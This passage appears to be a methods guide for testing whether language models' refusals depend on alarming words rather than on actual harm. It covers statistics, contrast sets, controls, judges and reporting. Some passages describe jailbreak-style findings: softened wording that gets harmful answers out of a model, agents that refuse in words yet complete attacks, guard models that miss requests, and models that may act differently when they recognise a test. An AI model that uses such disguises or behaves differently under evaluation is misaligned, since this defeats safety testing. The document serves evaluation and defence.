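This model's refusals depend on both harm and the cue, since changing either one changes the refusal rate. Among requests without crime words, the model refuses far more of the harmful ones than the harmless ones, but it still fails to refuse 60% of the harmful ones. In an ordinary test set, harmful requests contain crime words and harmless ones don't, so the test would cover only the cells with refusal rates of 98% and 2%, and the model would look almost perfect.

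The interaction means that the cue adds 58 points to refusals of harmful requests but only 28 to refusals of harmless ones. It is tempting to conclude that the model needs both harm and the cue before it refuses reliably. But a simple sum of the two could also produce an interaction, because percentages have little room to move near 0 and 100. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a measure from signal detection theory that allows for this:

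d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2. A higher d′ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, whatever its threshold. With the paper's small correction for extreme rates, d′ is 2.53 for requests with the cue and 1.75 for those without. If the effects of harm and the cue simply added together on the z scale, the two values would be the same. The difference is about 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.4. This is some evidence that the combined effect is larger than the sum, but much less than an interaction of 30 points suggests.

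### How certain the numbers are

The standard error of a refusal rate p measured on n unrelated requests is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a rate of 40% on 200 requests has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Combining the four cells gives 95% confidence intervals of about 48 to 58 points for the effect of harm, 38 to 48 for the effect of the cue, and 20 to 40 for their interaction.

These intervals treat all 800 requests as unrelated, although they come in sets of four. Paired resampling corrects this. The evaluator draws 200 sets at random with replacement, so some sets repeat and others are left out, and keeps the four requests in each set together. The evaluator then recalculates the effects, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

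An evaluator needs paired resampling whenever different cells contain versions of the same request. Suppose a subtler cue raises the refusal rate on 200 requests from 40% to 50%. If the two groups were unrelated, the interval for the effect would run from about 0 to 20 points. If both groups contain the same requests and the cue only ever adds refusals, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points.

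Related requests can also make a result look more certain than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the 200 sets in the example were 50 distinct sets, each in four nearly identical wordings that the model treated alike, the intervals would be twice as wide, and the interval for the interaction would run from about 11 to 49 points.

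A model may also refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on another. Asking several times gives a steadier estimate for each request, but ten answers to each of 200 requests are not 2,000 independent observations, so the evaluator should first average the results for each request. Miller advises against reducing this variation by making the model's answers less random, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

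### Making small edits

The bicycle requests follow the idea of *contrast sets*, which *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed for tests of language understanding. An expert changes a few words in an existing test item so that the correct answer changes. For example, a few new phrases can turn a negative film review into a positive one.

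Models did worse on the edited items in all ten of the tests Gardner and colleagues tried. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored about 94% on both versions, so the edits hadn't simply made the task harder. The researchers also measured *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. The model in the bicycle example handles 76.5% of the requests correctly, but it refuses only 40% of the harmful requests without the cue, so it can get all four requests right in at most 40% of the sets.

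"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" uses edits that change the correct answer but leave most of the wording alone. Applied to refusals, such edits test whether the model detects harm. A test of cue dependence also needs edits that change the wording but leave the correct answer alone. The paper recommends writing the edits without consulting a model's answers, since otherwise the set will reflect that model's peculiarities. Its experts mostly took one to three minutes per item, so 800 requests would take about 13 to 40 hours, plus time to check them.

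Sorting existing prompts into the four cells is quicker but riskier. Kwon took harmless prompts with alarming words from XSTest and harmless prompts without them from Alpaca, so the gap between their refusal rates also reflects any other differences between the two collections. Kwon therefore treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of the words.

### Controls

Any edit might affect refusals, whatever it says. According to *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching a blank image to harmless requests raised refusals by 20 to 39 percentage points, depending on the image's size and colour. A researcher who attached a picture of a weapon and compared the results with plain text might have blamed the weapon. Every cue therefore needs a neutral change of the same size and in the same place:

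effect of the cue = (change in refusals after adding the cue) − (change after the neutral edit)

Zhang and colleagues paired each alarming word with a harmless word of the same length. When they replaced an unimportant word in a request with a synonym, refusals changed by at most 2 points, so rewording alone had little effect on their models.

Evaluators also need to check that an edit hasn't changed how harmful the request is. When Zhang and colleagues added the ten words with the strongest effects to harmless prompts, 98.6% of the resulting refusals addressed the added word as part of the request. Such refusals are poor evidence of a shallow cue because the model was responding to a different request. Replacing a word inside the sentence avoids this problem, but a suitable replacement may not exist. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts in one collection, the researchers found none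 that kept the meaning and had no association with harm. In those prompts the word is part of what makes the request harmful and isn't a shallow cue, so the evaluator should exclude them and report the exclusion.

The raters shouldn't know the hypothesis. They should judge separately what a full answer would let someone do and how much the text reveals about the user's purpose. Zhang and colleagues used language models to check meaning and name human checks as the next step. A language model may share the sensitivities of the model under test, so it is a weak substitute for human raters.

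A single word can't represent a family of cues. Zhang and colleagues ranked tens of thousands of words by their effect on the internal signal for refusal, and the rankings agreed only partly between models. They had also hand-picked 24 words that they expected to reassure a model, but none of the six groups of words lowered refusals. An evaluator should therefore try perhaps ten or twenty cues from each family, choose some of them by systematic search, and check that the average effect doesn't come from only one or two cues.

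Finally, a developer should keep whole families of words and forms of request out of training and save them for testing. If the developer trains a model on harmless questions about "killing" computer processes, testing the model on the same questions can't show whether it has stopped relying on violent words in general. Outside evaluators don't know what the training data contained, so they need to write new requests and keep some of them private.

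### Could a word counter pass the test?

A test set can contain cues that the evaluator never thought of. To find them, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict which requests are harmful from word counts alone. If the classifier succeeds, a model could also pass the test by relying on vocabulary, so a good score doesn't show that the model understands harm. Wang and colleagues used this method and found that their probes' near-perfect scores were little evidence that the probes had detected anything beyond vocabulary.

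An evaluator can compare probes on a model's activations with a classifier that uses only the text of the prompt, as Tsatsos (2026) does in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a prompt. The evaluator trains it on some types of prompt and tests it on others, keeping prompts that share an alarming word on the same side of the split. On XSTest, a classifier using single words ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One using short runs of letters scored 73%. Probes on four models' activations scored between 88% and 93%, so they were picking up more than vocabulary.

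The probes' advantage was much less secure on OR-Bench prompts, where they scored between 67% and 84% and the letter-based classifier scored 64%. Tsatsos therefore recommends running the comparison on at least one collection that the probe wasn't trained on. An evaluator can also check whether prompt length alone separates harmful from harmless prompts. Length didn't distinguish XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in code, found that it was enough to separate its harmful and harmless texts.

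If a classifier that counts words scores high, the test can't show whether the model relies on the same words. A low score doesn't rule out every shallow cue in the test set, because such a classifier picks up almost nothing about grammar or the order of ideas.

### Turning the cue up in steps

The evaluator can find out how much of a cue the model needs by varying the cue in steps, as in the experiment with printed flies and wasps.

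In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that stated the aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 71 of the direct and 12 of the blunt ones. Two language models and two people confirmed that the intent was the same across versions, although the people were less consistent in telling direct from blunt.

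An indirect request may simply be a milder one. To check this, Karne graded the answers against the original request. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer, and two graders agreed that it gave at least one harmful answer to 297 of these. The indirect wording may still have given the model less evidence of bad intent than the blunt wording did, so explicitness is only partly a shallow cue.

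With more steps, an evaluator can find where the model refuses half the time. Suppose the model refuses 20%, 35%, 60%, 90% and 98% of harmful requests over five steps of increasingly alarming wording, and 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 50% of matched harmless requests. Refusals reach 50% at about step 2.6 for the harmful requests and at step 5 for the harmless ones. If the steps are about equally large, the harm has the same effect on refusal as 2.4 steps of alarming wording.

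*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, because a single point may fall where the model always refuses or never does. The response can also change too abruptly to measure this way. For the open model GPT-OSS, only 5.6% of items fell in the middle range, and the paper recommends switching to a gradual measurement inside the model.

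### When to look inside the model or retrain it

Measuring internal signals is also worthwhile when the evaluator has to recommend a fix, because refusal rates can't show whether the model in the bicycle example detected the harm in the requests it failed to refuse. With suitable controls, changing an internal feature directly, as in the study of grammar and refusal, can help the evaluator find out.

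Retraining is the right test for finding where a cue came from. Xue and colleagues used it to trace false refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. It can also show whether a repair works for the expected reason. After Karne retrained a guard model on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98% of the requests that Gemma would answer, up from 24%. With the same data but without the three wordings, it caught only 42%, so the variety of wording accounted for most of the gain. The guard also flagged more harmless text, and after Karne added harmless requests in matching steps to correct this, it caught 89%.

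### Scoring what the answer enables

Some evaluators also rely on a shallow cue, the presence of refusal phrases. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers that tried to get harmful answers from language models. Fourteen of the papers looked for refusal phrases, and 23 did not define harm.

Such scoring can be badly wrong in either direction. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that one scheme, which counts alarming words in the answer, gives 30 to a polite refusal that mentions harm and illegality and 0 to a dangerous answer without the listed words. An agent can also refuse in words and do the harm anyway. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 5% to 28% of the successful attacks in one benchmark included a refusal.

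Software that judges the whole answer is better but can still be wrong. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. One author labelled 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's as harmful. HarmBench's classifier flagged 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% and 7.7%, so the two tools ranked the models' safety in opposite orders. HarmBench's classifier missed many answers containing misinformation. The moderation tool flagged 32 refusals by Llama 3, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. A guard model can make the opposite mistake of treating refusal wording as a sign that an answer is harmless.

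These errors are especially damaging in a two-by-two test. If the judge reacts to crime words in the answers, it will make more mistakes in the cells with the cue, and the evaluator will attribute the judge's cue dependence to the model. The evaluator should have people label perhaps 50 answers from each cell, then compare the judge's error rates across cells.

An evaluator should judge a response by what it would enable somebody to do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the versions released in August, explains that OpenAI scores its tests of disguised requests by whether the response "meaningfully facilitates" harm. A general safety tip then counts as safe even without a refusal, and a usable recipe counts as harmful even if it begins with an apology. The evaluator should still record refusals separately, because the test is meant to find what causes them. Having both scores also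 helps reveal suppression.

The rule should distinguish doing what the request asked from producing something that could cause harm, as Wan and colleagues do. A ridiculous fake news story fulfils the request but could hardly cause harm. One person did all their labelling, and could judge whether code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. The evaluator needs experts to label responses on specialised topics.

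### Making the test resemble real use

An evaluator can do all this well and still choose the wrong requests to test. Standard test sets become less informative as models improve. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and found that three of its four datasets on refusing harmful requests were saturated, meaning that they no longer showed useful differences between models. Models may also recognise a familiar kind of test and behave differently in it.

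OpenAI responded to saturation with Production Benchmarks, built from difficult conversations that resemble those in real use. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave unacceptable responses in about 18% of the difficult harassment cases, whereas a separate estimate from representative conversations found that about 0.056% of the model's turns might have broken the harassment policy.

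Difficult cases are better for comparing models and finding weaknesses, while representative cases are better for estimating how often users will meet a problem. But choosing cases that older models got wrong puts those models at a disadvantage, so a newer model may score better on them without being better overall. Neither kind of test replaces the two-by-two design, because real conversations don't vary the cue and the harm separately. An evaluator can combine the approaches by editing real requests to vary each one separately.

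An evaluator also has to read the responses marked as failures, because a score can fall as a result of how the test classifies requests. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow but the test classified as violations.

A realism check can show whether edited or simulated material stands out. For a test of coding agents, OpenAI simulated the responses of outside tools and asked another model to pick the real record from each pair. The model picked correctly 52.5% of the time, barely above chance. An evaluator could run the same check on edited requests mixed with real ones. A near-chance result would only show that one judge couldn't tell them apart, though, and a more capable model might.

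### What to report, and when to test again

Readers need enough detail to judge whether the cue caused the difference. A report should give:

- the refusal rate and the rate of harmful answers in each of the four cells, with the number of requests, for every cue as well as on average
- confidence intervals that keep related requests together
- the effect of the neutral edits and the word counter's score
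- how often the human raters agreed and how many requests they threw out
- the judge's instructions, version and cut-off, and its error rate in each cell
- the model's version, the date, the number of attempts per request, and whether filters and standing instructions were switched on

The cut-off can greatly change the share of answers counted as harmful. When Wan and colleagues applied two common cut-offs to the same scores from one judge, the share was 4.6% with one and 1.3% with the other. If a system includes a guard model, the evaluator should also report how many of the requests that the language model answers are caught by the guard. One of Karne's guards caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused, but only 4% of those Gemma answered.

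An evaluator can usually publish the harmless requests in full. Readers could reuse the disguises in harmful requests that the model answered, so it is safer to describe those requests in general terms and share the exact wording only with the developer and trusted researchers. Keeping them private also makes them less likely to end up in training data and spoil the next test.

A failed test shows that refusals depend on a cue, but a pass proves much less. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because nobody can write every variation of a request. A model that ignores crime words may still depend on grammar, tone or language. Even for the cue tested, a model that correctly refuses all 200 test requests may fail up to about 1.5% of the time, which a persistent adversary could exploit.

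Evaluators need both fixed sets of test requests and attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced an older set of disguised requests with conversations in which the attacker probes, adapts and escalates. A fixed set can't include disguises invented after it was written, but it is better for measuring the effect of a single cue, because an adaptive attacker changes many things at once.

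A developer should repeat the tests after every change to the model or its filters, and whenever people start using a new kind of disguise. The developer should keep some old requests in the set to show whether an earlier weakness has returned. Because the requests and scoring rules will change, the developer should also run the previous model on the new version of the test. OpenAI does this in its system cards, and it warns against comparing the results with scores from earlier cards.
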